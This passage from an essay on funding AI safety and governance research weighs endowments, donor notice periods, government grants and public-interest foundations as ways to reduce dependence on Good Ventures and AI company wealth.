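The most complete protection is an endowment, which a research group invests so that it can spend the income. After GovAI left Oxford, Open Philanthropy's support for it averaged about $4.4 million a year. Replacing that support would take an endowment of about $110 million, paying out 4 per cent a year. Few donors would give that much to a young organisation, and an endowed group that stopped doing useful work could carry on indefinitely. But endowments may become more attractive because Good Ventures does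 not intend to last forever. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was approaching the rate of spending needed to use up its money as its founders planned.

Long notice periods are a cheaper option. A donor could promise two years of declining support before it leaves. This would have helped the grantees Good Ventures dropped but not FTX's, since a bankrupt donor cannot keep such a promise, so groups also need their own reserves. Donors could also publish what they refuse to fund. One reader of Muehlhauser's post argued that a funder as important as Good Ventures should be open about such limits so that other donors know where their money is most needed.

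Governments could supply money that does not depend on AI shares, but the same donors sometimes help fund public programmes. The National Science Foundation, which funds academic science in the United States, planned to spend $20 million on technical AI safety research in 2023 and 2024, and $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy. Public money also poses risks for governance researchers, who may need to criticise the government that pays them.

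The public interest foundations partly reduce this dependence. The fortunes behind Ford, MacArthur and several of their partners came from older industries, and a large endowment with varied investments would lose little if one AI company failed. Mozilla is an exception, since most of its income comes from a search agreement with Google, which also develops AI. Humanity AI gives researchers who study rights, work and democracy a source of funding other than Good Ventures and the AI companies.

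That is less useful to someone who studies how to prevent an AI catastrophe, because Humanity AI has different priorities. Groups that work on audits, incident reports or liability could still make a case to both kinds of funder. Hewlett may be a better alternative for security researchers, though its new programme could replace only a small part of what Coefficient Giving spends.
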